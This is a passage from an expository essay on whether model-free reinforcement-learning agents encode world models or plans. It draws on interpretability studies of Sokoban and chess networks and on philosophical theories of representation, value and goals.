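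An agent encodes information if someone could recover it from the agent's values, choices or internal states. The agent uses the information if changing it would change the agent's choices in the appropriate way. Richens and colleagues are clear that their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a world model. They do not claim that the agent plans with the model or knows anything about its world in a deeper sense.

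An agent can choose perfectly from a lookup table without using the probability that we could recover from it. For the test with ten tries and a probability of 0.7, the table would list b as the first action for every k from 0 to 6, and a for every k from 7 to 10. We could estimate the probability from where the entries change, between 6 and 7. But when k is 3, the agent looks up only the entry for 3, so the entries we used for the estimate don't affect its choice. If the probability dropped to 0.4, a planner could change one number and choose correctly for every k, while the agent with the table would have to correct several entries separately.

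A successor representation is a less artificial case. We can calculate from it where going left leads, but the agent could not use that information to adapt when the experimenter swapped the rooms. How much information we can recover from an agent is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do in a revaluation test.

Some researchers use "world model" more loosely. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studies the value function of an agent trained in the survival game Crafter. This value function is a neural network called a critic. The study changes one thing about a situation, keeps the rest fixed, and records how the critic's prediction changes. It concludes that the critic forms a world model after enough training. Tests like these can show that the value depends on the right features of a situation, which suggests that the critic has learned more than a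 few memorised scenes. But a value can respond to the right features without any prediction of the next state, as with the sour smell at the fork.

To show that an agent uses a model, an experimenter has to change the relevant information inside the agent and see whether its choices change to match, as researchers have tried to do with neural networks. This test can't be run on the agent at the fork, because the recovered map exists only in the investigator's calculation. The experiments with the simulated arm show how much it matters that the model is outside the agent. The original agents had learned only to reach four fingertip positions. Producing a policy that could reach a chosen speed of rotation required recovering the model with P-learning and then doing another round of training inside it.

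## Networks trained without a model that learn to plan

Unlike the table of values at the fork, a neural network has somewhere to store a plan. It computes its output through many intermediate numbers, called activations, and training can shape these in any way that raises the return. "Model-free" describes only how engineers built and trained the network, so the network may still have learned to predict next states and search through them. Researchers have looked for this most thoroughly in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

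### Sokoban and extra time to think

A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right and pushes any box in its way, as long as the square behind the box is free. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty on every step.

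Even without walls, four boxes can be placed on 64 squares in 635,376 ways, and so can four targets, which makes over 400 billion combinations. The usual training set has 900,000 levels, so an agent that solves new levels must have learned something more general than a memorised list of positions and good moves.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network for such puzzles. It is recurrent, meaning that it carries activations over from one step to the next. The most studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick". The layers keep the shape of the board, so every square has its own activations, and the same learned weights apply at every square. The network outputs a policy, which picks the moves, and an estimate of the discounted return,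 which helps to train the policy.

Guez and colleagues asked whether we should define planning by its mechanism (explicit look-ahead with a model) or by its effect (foresight). They questioned the first definition because it might exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They therefore looked for three signs of planning in behaviour: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time.

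After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. When it had only 10,000 levels to learn from, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. Making trained DRC networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level raised their success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, whereas a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

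The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so the improvement must come from further computation on the same information. Extra time wouldn't help an agent that looks up stored values, since the values at the fork would still be 9 and 7.2 however long it waited. The result doesn't show what the extra computation is. It could be a search through possible moves, or some other process that gradually settles on a good answer.

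### Reading a plan from the activations

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a DRC network that solved 97.3% of new levels. The paper sets three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. These conditions require some prediction of consequences but no separate world model.

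They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never.

The team trained linear probes to look for the answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. The smallest probes used only one layer's 32 activations for one square. For comparison, the team trained similar probes on the board itself. The scores below are averages over the five answers, calculated from the published results for each answer. A perfect score is 1, and a probe can't score well by always answering "never".

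| What the probe sees | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3×3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of the network's final layer | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| A 3×3 patch of the final layer | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The first probe does badly because one square of the board contains almost no information about the route. The probe that reads the network's activations at one square does well, and this result is more important. It shows that by the time the agent moves, the network has combined information from across the board and stored, at each square, what is going to happen there.

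When the team drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Standing still for five steps gave the network 15 extra ticks, during which the probes' predictions of the rest of the level became more accurate. Across networks from different stages of training, extra time began to help solve more levels at about the stage when the probes could read these arrows well.

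The team also tested whether the network stored an action for each of the next ten steps. Probes for these actions did only slightly better than probes given the board. The network therefore seems to organize its plan by location on the board more than by time step.

On levels designed to make the process visible, the routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. In one level, the first route pushed a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have failed because the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced it. Bush and colleagues treat such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. This is their weakest evidence, because it consists of selected examples that need interpretation.

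A probe can also appear to find a plan in an agent that has none. A trained agent's future moves depend on the present board, so any activations that describe the board in a convenient form will help to predict them. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban. For MuZero, an agent that searches with a learned model, access to its simulated moves raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. Access to activations helped only moderately, both for DRC and for an ordinary model-free agent that shows no sign of planning. They note that the activations might contain plans or might just be easier to learn from than the raw board. Prediction accuracy alone cannot show which is the case.

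### Making the agent take the longer route

Interventions can show whether an agent's internal plan affects its choice of actions or only describes it, because changing a description that plays no part in the choice would leave the choice unchanged. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They used the probes' weights to edit the agent's activations, adding the pattern for "never" at each square on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the pattern for the direction that follows that route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

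In some levels the agent chose which path to take, and in others it chose where to push a box. As a control, the team made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe pattern | Agent's path: random pattern | Box route: probe pattern | Box route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
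| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely. With only two routes available, anything that puts the agent off the short one may send it down the other, so disruption probably explains some of the probe patterns' successes too. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer, where the probe patterns beat the random ones by only about 25 points. In the third layer the gap is over 70 points for both kinds of route, which is hard to explain by disruption alone. The team had also marked only the first square of the long route, and when they read the plan again after the edit, the network had filled in the rest.

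Another set of levels tested whether an edit could replace thinking time. In these levels, one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The obvious first push seals the corridor. The agent solved none of the 200 levels when it moved at once, but most of them when it first stood still for a few steps. Adding an arrow for stepping into the corridor supplied part of the plan that the network normally needed more ticks to work out, and let the agent solve levels that it would otherwise have failed.

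Unlike the recovered map of the maze, this information about the future is inside the agent, and the agent uses it. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in DRC networks of other shapes. In preliminary work, they also found them in a 24-block network without recurrence, where the plan seemed to improve from one block to the next.

### How the network builds and drops a route

Tracing the plan through the network's own weights would make the Sokoban results depend less on the choice of probe. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did much of this for another DRC network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's three layers have 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. The team inspected them all and found that 59, which they call path channels, stored parts of a route. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square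 means that the network will push a box right from there.

To check the labels, they erased what each path channel had carried over from earlier and let the network recompute it from the current board. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The network extends a route with small grids of weights that copy activity from a square to its neighbour. In a simplified corridor of five squares, with a box on the first and a target on the fifth, the agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first activates the "box right" channel at square 1, because the box is there, and at square 4, because a push from there would reach the target. One set of weights then extends the activity forward to square 2, and another extends it backward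 to square 3, which completes the route. Other weights extend routes around corners, but they are weaker, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

These weights contain part of a world model, since activity in the "box right" channel spreads to the square where a push to the right would put the box. The network learned this only because routes built that way led to reward.

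Walls produce negative numbers. When a route runs into a wall, the same weights that extended the route carry the negative number back along it, and the last part of the route fades. The network can then take a turn it had passed over. In one level, a route growing back from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. It faded back to an earlier junction and took another turn, which led to the box. When the team forced the number at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall.

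If two good routes start from the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one remains active. When the team cut the connections behind this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active.

This fits the three conditions for planning fairly well, but the evaluation is cruder than in forward search, which adds up the rewards on each route. The Sokoban network mainly removes routes that can't work. It also tends to select short routes, because activity spreads only a few squares per tick and a short route usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They compare the activity in the path channels to a Q-function because it marks how promising each push is. However, they found that this activity does not decrease with the length of the route, even though every step reduces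 the reward.

They also found that the earlier probes had detected something real but were somewhat misleading. The probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, which made them less effective for steering the agent. Edits to the channels for the agent's own movement produced a chosen alternative action 53% of the time, compared with 21% for edits based on probes. For box movements, the rates were closer, at 86% and 83%.

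Some channels carry a little information about the order of pushes. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one once the first push is over. The channels therefore represent more than the boxes' routes, but far less than the timing of every move.

The team could not interpret 21 of the channels. They worked out the mechanisms in detail in one network, then found the main ones in four others trained from different starting points.

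### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess engines usually combine a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search from the engine Leela Chess Zero and studied the network that proposes moves. This network processes a position in a single pass and outputs a probability for each legal move.

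The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The researchers replaced the network's activations at a single square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where the player's second move would land, such as h4, lowered the probability of the correct first move, for example from 50% to 13%. Doing it at most other squares had much less effect. They also found a connection that often carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Setting the strength of this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of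 the network.

Jenner and colleagues looked only for a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers several lines. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

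Leela's network learned to match the results of searches by an earlier version, and those searches used the rules of chess, so it is not a clear example of planning learned without a model. The network is close to the imitator that Guez and colleagues imagined, and it suggests that a network can acquire some look-ahead by copying a planner's conclusions. This example doesn't show that reward alone would have been enough, but the Sokoban networks are better evidence for that.

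A network can also look ahead without acting on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer, but a different move had replaced it by the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters.

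The signs of look-ahead were still present in the forgotten puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The final layers had shifted towards safe moves, but the solutions usually involved a sacrifice. When the team edited the activations to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The search that supplies the training targets would have put 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so the training method does not explain the network's failures.

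Leela's network also estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the player's chances higher in the position after the right move than in the one after the move it chose, so its values were accurate enough to identify the better move. But these are values of positions, so they can guide a choice only if something works out which position each move leads to, as with V(L) and V(R) at the fork. The full engine's search does this, and with enough search it solves the forgotten puzzles.

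### Language models

There is much less evidence about hidden plans in language models trained by reinforcement learning. These models are also a poor test of what model-free training can do by itself, because they have usually learned to predict enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. A plan inside one could come from that earlier stage.

*ParaScopes* (2025) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward, changes how models represent upcoming text. Such a change might help a model plan, but it doesn't show that the model forms a plan and follows it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the cautious term "planning-compatible representations" for those from which probes can predict later words, such as a rhyme from the line break before it. The control is ordinary text, where such representations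 should be absent.

Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban agent revises its routes with the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, sometimes corrects its own mistakes as it reasons in writing. The two are similar, but DeepSeek-R1 makes its corrections in text that it can read back, while the Sokoban agent revises its route in its activations, between moves.

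### What the plans show about values

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the chess and Sokoban findings "task-specific and horizon-bound". "Horizon-bound" fits Jenner and colleagues' probe, which looks for one particular later move, but not the arrows in Sokoban, which cover the rest of the level. "Task-specific" is fair. Every push in Sokoban has exactly one result, so one arrow per square is enough to describe a plan. If boxes sometimes slid an extra square, the network would need a plan that branched. DRC's design also helps it plan in Sokoban. Its activations have the shape of the board and its weights are the same at every square, so what it learns about a push to the right on one square applies to all of them. Bush and colleagues accept that this makes the network unusually well suited to such puzzles, and leave open whether a general-purpose network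 would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

The findings show that an agent can learn to plan when its training uses only rewards and estimates of return, but not that a value function is a plan or contains one. In DRC, the plan is in the activations from which the network computes both its policy and its value estimate, which is a single number. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network computes this number by roughly counting the squares on the planned route, which would make sense because each step is penalized. If so, the value depends on the plan, but no one could recover the route from the value alone.

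By contrast, the table's 9 at the fork comes from past updates, and no further computation lies behind it that could contain a plan. The findings of Bush and colleagues therefore give no reason to think the table plans, though they are a reason not to judge whether a network like DQN plans from the fact that it outputs action values. Two networks could output the same values while one works out a route and the other responds to familiar features of the screen.

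The network and the table also respond differently to a revaluation test. Bush and colleagues show examples in which a wall appears partway through a level and blocks the planned route, which never happened in training. The network plans a new route with no change to its weights. The table could not do this when the experimenter swapped the rooms, although the Sokoban agent has the advantage of seeing the change.

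Suppose the experimenter makes one of the targets worthless but leaves its appearance the same. The network receives only the board as input, never the reward, so the change would not affect its activations. It would keep planning routes to the worthless target and pushing boxes there until further training changed its weights. A successor representation has the opposite strengths, since it adapts to new rewards but not to new routes.

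## Whether a learned value represents consequences

Editing the Sokoban network's plan changes where the agent goes. Likewise, lowering the 9 in the table to 7 would make the agent go right at the fork. That alone doesn't make the 9 a representation of anything, just as a key isn't about doors even though filing it down changes which doors it opens. We also need an account of what makes an inner state about something, and the best-known accounts differ on whether the 9 represents anything.

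### What an account of content has to explain

In philosophy, a representation's content is what it is about. A road sign gets its content from the people who put it up and read it. Thoughts can't all get their content from other thoughts, so it must have some other source. Shea (2018) notes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that there is still no agreed account of that source. The same problem applies to the 9. We call it an estimate of return because that is the textbook term, but it is unclear whether it would still be one if nobody described it that way.

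Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, follows the philosopher William Ramsey in separating what makes a state work as a representation from what gives it its particular content. An account of the first is too generous if it counts a doorstop as representing the instruction to stop just because it stops a door. An account must also allow for error, because a state that could never be wrong would only be an effect of whatever caused it. Asking what would make the 9 wrong is therefore a good way to find out what, if anything, it represents.

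### A state that learning puts to work

In Fred Dretske's 1988 account, an inner state first indicates some condition, meaning that it normally occurs only when the condition holds. Learning then gives the state control over a movement because the state indicates that condition. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the condition, and it is in error if it occurs when the condition doesn't hold.

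At the fork, the best fit is the internal state that registers that the agent is at S. Learning connected this state to turning left because it occurs at S, where turning left leads to reward. It therefore represents that the agent is now at the fork, and it would be in error if a similar corner elsewhere triggered it.

The 9 fits Dretske's account less well. Learning produced it as the strength of the connection between being at S and turning left, rather than putting to use a state that already indicated something. A defender could reply that the number follows the return during training, and that the choice rule uses it for that reason. But an engineer wrote the choice rule (in an animal, evolution would have produced it), and Dretske thought that only learning within an individual's life lets a state's content explain what that individual does. On a strict reading, then, the 9 represents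 nothing. The account fits neural networks better. If training on a video game strengthens the influence of a unit that responds when the ball nears the edge of the screen, that unit comes to represent the ball's position.

### What the users of the number need

Ruth Millikan explains what a state represents by how other systems use it. A honeybee's dance varies with the direction of nectar, and other bees fly off accordingly. Their flight normally succeeds only if there is nectar in that direction, so the dance represents that there is nectar there. The dance also directs the bees to fly there. Millikan calls a state that both describes and directs a pushmi-pullyu representation. The dance's content comes from a general rule linking angles to directions, so, as Shea explains, a dance at exactly 42.5° has content even if no bee has ever danced at that angle.

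The agent's values also follow a general rule, so a value of 6.19 that occurs only once in training can have a content too. For the choice rule, the values describe left as better than right. This rule picks the larger of 9 and 7.2, so only their order matters, and 90 and 72 would work just as well. The learning rule compares the 9 with the reward received plus the discounted value of L, so the amount matters, and for this rule the values describe how much return to expect. A single state can have two contents. Shea gives the example of a chicken's alarm call, which warns other chickens of a predator and signals to the predator that the chicken has seen it.

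It is less clear that the 9 directs anything, because the 7.2 is the same kind of state, used by the same processes, and it doesn't send the agent right. The command to go left comes from comparing the two values. Even this command is a borderline case on Ward's account, which counts a directive state as a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. An intention to get the last ingredient for dinner meets this condition, since the person may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger, because it has just one way to act.

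A rat could carry out "go left" by running, limping or swimming, so the internal state that causes its turn may represent entering the left passage. But that state doesn't represent getting the cheese, because it could not send the rat there by another route if the passage were blocked. Ward also requires that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Lowering the learned value from 9 to 8 doesn't change where the agent goes, but lowering it to 7 sends the agent to the other room.

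In an animal, the users of a learned value need more than reward. Haas points out that an animal doesn't receive points from outside, as a video game player does, so its brain has to assign reward to sensations such as the taste of an apple. Suppose evolution made sweet tastes rewarding because sweet food is usually nourishing, and a rat learns to go left for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. The rat's learned value is accurate about the reward signal, but on Millikan's account it is probably still in error, because animals with such values survived by finding nourishment.

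The content of a learned value depends on what reward stands for, which is disputed. De Font Reaulx contrasts a nativist view, in which reward comes from innate sources such as food, sex and harm, with a view in which reward comes from achieving acquired goals such as truth or fairness. On the second view, a person's learned values could represent how well an act serves fairness, although the learning rule would be the same.

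### Content that explains success

Shea keeps Millikan's emphasis on use but adds that a state must carry information about what it represents. A state F carries exploitable information about a condition G if F makes G more likely, or less likely, throughout some region and for a single underlying reason. For the first case:

P(G | F) > P(G)

Requiring a single reason excludes lucky matches. If we moved the agent to an unrelated maze where going left also returned 9, its stored value would be correct only by accident.

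The stored value 9 carries information about several things, including the return, passage L and the cheese. Shea identifies its content by asking which of these relations most directly explains how the agent succeeds at what learning has shaped it to do. Correct representation should then explain the agent's success, and misrepresentation its failure. We can apply this test by changing the maze while keeping the stored values at 9 and 7.2.

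| Change in the maze | "Left returns 9" | "Left is better than right" | "Left leads to cheese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese disappears | false | false | false |
| Nuts worth 10 replace the cheese | true | true | false |
| A smaller cheese is worth 9 | false | true | true |
| The water becomes worth 12 | true | false | true |

The agent takes the better passage in exactly the rows where "left is better than right" is true. Further experience changes the value of going left in exactly the rows where "left returns 9" is false. Neither the agent's success nor its learning depends on whether "left leads to cheese" is true. When nuts replace the cheese, the agent does as well as before and has nothing to correct. By Shea's test, the 9 is about the return from going left, and it is wrong when that return is not 9.

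Shea reaches a similar conclusion about a register in the brain whose activity rises with the number of items a person perceives. It responds to objects, tones and flashes of light, while a separate state keeps track of which kind of item it is. Shea argues that the register always represents number, rather than tones on some occasions and objects on others, because the shared scale lets someone judge whether there were more tones than dots. The agent's values also put cheese and water on one scale so that it can compare them. The case that a value represents cheese would be stronger in an agent that had never received reward from anything else, or in one with separate values for food and water, as Millidge and colleagues propose.

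The 9 is also descriptive by Shea's definitions. A directive representation works by bringing something about, whereas a descriptive one works because something is already the case. It is already true that going left would return 9, whether or not the agent goes left. In a simple system that calculates how likely each available action is to bring reward, Shea gives directive content only to the outputs, which start one action or another.

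### What the error signal is about

The prediction error, δ, gives another reason to treat values as representations. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that had learned that a cue came about a second before fruit juice. The neurons fired strongly when juice came without the cue. When the cue came first, they responded to it and not to the juice, and when the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped. This pattern matches the difference between expected and received reward rather than how pleasant the juice was.

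Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that the reward prediction error signal represents something about the content of another representation. It is like a remark that Monday's weather forecast was too high, which concerns the forecast's content, rather than a remark that the forecast was in small print, which does not. The signal describes the current feedback as higher or lower than the reward expected from an action, and by how much, and it directs the system to revise the expectation in proportion. Because it both describes and directs, it is a pushmi-pullyu representation, although the value it corrects is not.

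If Shea is right that the error signal is about the value's content, the value must have content. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* also describes that content as a single estimate of the reward expected from a behaviour, in a system with no component that represents causal relationships. But Shea's argument can't establish this content on its own, because a critic who thinks that the value is only a connection strength can say that δ is only the amount by which the strength changes, and that neither is about anything. The argument works for those who already have a reason to attribute content to values, such as the argument from success and failure.

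Shea's example is also simpler than the fork because its rewards are immediate. When the agent steps from the fork into L, δ compares the agent's old estimate with another estimate. On the first trip after the cheese has gone bad, both estimates are still 9, so δ is 0. This is correct if δ is about the match between the value and the current feedback, but wrong if δ is about the match between the value and the actual return, which will be 0. The first reading fits the learning rule better, since the rule can't use the return until the agent gets further. On that reading, δ can be accurate even when the value it leaves unchanged is badly wrong.

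### That an act will pay and what it will bring

The agent at the fork is in the position you would be in if a trusted friend told you that the left-hand envelope was worth more to you than the right-hand one but refused to say what was inside. You could choose well, but you wouldn't know what your choice would bring. You couldn't prepare for the contents or warn someone who was allergic to them, and you wouldn't know to change your mind if you heard that concert tickets had become worthless.

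The 9 can represent the return from going left, which is a fact about the consequences, without representing any event that will produce it. Many different outcomes would produce the same number. This is a good argument against saying that the 9 represents which outcome will occur, but the 9 can still represent a quantity that those outcomes share. Similarly, a bathroom scale represents weight even though it gives the same reading for a child and a suitcase of equal weight.

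On the other side, one can argue that the number represents the cheese because the cheese shaped it, it varies with the cheese, and it guides the agent because it varies in this way. Being shaped by something is not enough, since a scar doesn't represent the knife that made it. The other two points are stronger because they explain why the agent's success is no accident. But the number varies with the cheese only through reward. It would stay at 9 if nuts worth 10 replaced the cheese, and it would change if the cheese stayed but lost its worth, once the agent had travelled the route again. The number guides the agent because of its connection with reward, so the argument supports the claim that it represents payoff but adds no support for the claim that it represents cheese.

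Martin Butz, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard made much the same distinction in 2003, in a taxonomy of anticipation for artificial agents and animals. They divided anticipation into four kinds, based on what a system predicts and what the prediction affects.

| Kind of anticipation | What the system predicts | What the prediction affects | A version at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Nothing | Nothing | Stores only "at S, go left" |
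| Payoff | Reward | Choice | Compares 9 with 7.2 |
| Sensory | Coming states or stimuli | Perception | Recognises the cheese faster because it expects the smell, but chooses by 9 and 7.2 |
| State | Coming states | Choice | Simulates both routes and picks the better |

All four agents go left. The agent with only implicit anticipation is suited to its future because of how it was built or trained, but it holds nothing that could be accurate or inaccurate about that future. Its rule can be bad only in that following it turns out badly. The payoff agent holds an estimate that can be false before the agent takes a step. The agents in the first two rows therefore differ in what they represent, even though they behave the same way in an unchanged maze.

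Some agents fall between rows of the taxonomy. Values learned with several discount factors predict when reward will come, which is more than a single payoff but less than a state. A successor representation belongs in the last row because it predicts states and its predictions affect choice, but it gives only how often each state will follow, not the order. The taxonomy is most useful for showing that an agent can anticipate in several senses, and that a plain value function does so only in one of the weaker ones.

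### Belief, desire or both

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, I should change my belief. If I want milk in the fridge and there isn't any, I should go to the shop. By this test, the learned value of 9 resembles a belief, because the learning rule lowers it when the return is lower than 9.

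Beliefs alone are not usually thought to motivate action, however, and the 9 seems to move the agent without a separate desire for reward. One explanation is that the choice rule plays the role of a desire. A person who believes that one job pays more than another, and wants money, takes the better-paid job. The agent's estimates correspond to that person's belief, and its rule of picking the larger estimate corresponds to wanting money. The agent doesn't need to represent reward as something to pursue, because its design gives it no other use for the estimates.

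Some theories locate desire in the values themselves. On the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory, as Haas describes it, to desire something for its own sake is to use one's capacity to represent it in order to treat it as a reward. The simplest agent at the fork has no representation of cheese, so on this theory it can't desire cheese. The theory does not cover wanting something as a means, such as taking the bus for the sake of the environment. Haas's own theory does, because it counts expected value as well as reward, and it implies that the agent desires to go left. On a related view, which de Font Reaulx calls valuationism and credits to Sripada, a single state both registers expected value and steers behaviour, through simple representations that require no concepts.

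Learning gives values another role that resembles desire. Shea discusses rats that have often seen a light come on just before food. They then learn to do things that turn on the light, even if no food follows during that learning. Shea takes this as a strong sign that a state which once described the light now directs the animal to bring it about. Temporal-difference learning can explain the behavior more simply. The light has acquired a value, which passes back to the actions that turn it on, just as L's value of 10 passes back to the left turn. L's value is an estimate of what will follow from L, and it also acts as a reward for the step before L.

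On balance, the stored value is closer to a belief, with a content such as "going left returns 9", though a very isolated one. Someone who believed that the left passage was worth taking, and then learned that cheese was now disgusting, would normally connect the two, but the table can't. Shea deliberately leaves ordinary beliefs and desires out of the theory, which is about simpler states below the level of the whole person, and the 9 is a better example of those.

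### How the agent divides the world

Before a table can hold values, someone or something has to decide what counts as a state and what counts as an action. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that in people these divisions are part of what they value. In one example, Masha has given up a religious life and sincerely rejects its rules, but she still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. She would end up with different meals if she asked whether to have spicy or mild food. In another, Hamza cares about birds but chooses between windows by whether they have one pane or two, even though the coating matters far more to birds.

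On a cautious reading, such divisions merely reflect past or present values, but Aronowitz argues that they also have other sources. For example, French speakers are more likely than German speakers to see a new event begin when a moving person changes direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs. People rarely revise all these divisions when their goals change, partly because doing so would take a lot of effort. Since the divisions steer choices and current rewards don't fully explain them, Aronowitz concludes that they are a partly separate place where values are found. On this view, Masha is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict by changing either side. We might instead call her divisions an old habit of thought that affects her choices, which would explain the same behaviour without adding to her values.

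Such divisions affect what an agent learns to do at the fork, where a sour smell reveals spoiled cheese. Suppose the cheese is spoiled on half of all days, and two agents face the same rooms with the same rewards. An agent whose states include the smell goes left on ordinary days and right on sour ones, for an average return of 8.1. An agent whose states leave out the smell learns a single value for left. If it samples both passages and learns slowly, that value settles near 4.5, so it goes right every day, for a return of 7.2.

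The 4.5 is correct as an average over days, but the return on any single day is never 4.5. So what a value represents, and when it is false, depends on which situations the agent treats as the same. This grouping may not also express something the agent cares about. Aronowitz accepts that if a designer chooses an agent's states to suit its rewards, the states reflect only those rewards. The simple agent at the fork is of this kind, so Aronowitz's argument bears more on what its values represent than on whether it has further values.

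### Values attached to acts in moral judgement

The psychologist Fiery Cushman used the difference between the two kinds of value to explain a conflict in moral judgement. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push one person in front of it to save five. In Cushman's 2013 account, one system assigns value to outcomes and chooses the act with the best result, so it favours saving the five in both cases. The other assigns value directly to acts, based on what has followed them in the past. Pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, while pulling a switch has not, so this system gives pushing a low value even when it would save lives.

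In an earlier experiment, Cushman and colleagues had people perform pretend acts of violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. They showed more physical signs of stress than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar harmless movements. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so a stored value for the act explains the reaction more easily than the expected outcome does. However, the sight of a realistic injury might also have upset them more when they caused it themselves.

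Alisabeth Ayars objected in 2016 that a low learned value is not yet a moral judgement. People learn to avoid many acts, such as touching a hot stove, without thinking them wrong. A value can represent that an act tends to go badly for the agent, but "this is wrong" means something else, so the theory has to explain where the rest of the judgement's content comes from. Ayars also found little evidence for one of the theory's main predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge the same acts differently.

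A further problem is that people judge a deliberate push more harshly than an accidental one, even when the movement and the harm are the same. A system that learns values for acts could reproduce this if it treated the two pushes as different acts, but Ayars argues that the assumptions this requires lack support. The system would have to sort acts by intention before it could learn a separate value for each, and the learning rule does not specify that sorting.

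## Whether maximising return amounts to having a goal

In an unchanged maze, the trained agent at the fork acts exactly as it would if it wanted to maximise discounted return. On the simplest view, having a goal just means behaving as if one were maximising something, so the agent has a goal.

### A utility function for every agent

Two theorems about rational choice seem to support this view. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered someone who chooses between gambles with known probabilities. They assumed that the person can rank any two gambles, never ranks them in a circle, and treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. They also assumed that mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change which the person prefers. They proved that we can then give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with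 the higher average utility.

Suppose someone likes water as much as an 80% chance of cheese and a 20% chance of nothing. If cheese has a utility of 10 and nothing has a utility of 0, water must have a utility of 8. The statistician Leonard Savage extended this result in 1954 to choices where nobody supplies the probabilities. Someone who would rather bet on the cheese being on the left than on the right, for the same prize, presumably thinks the left is more likely. From enough choices like this, we can work out both the person's probabilities and their utilities, provided the choices meet Savage's conditions.

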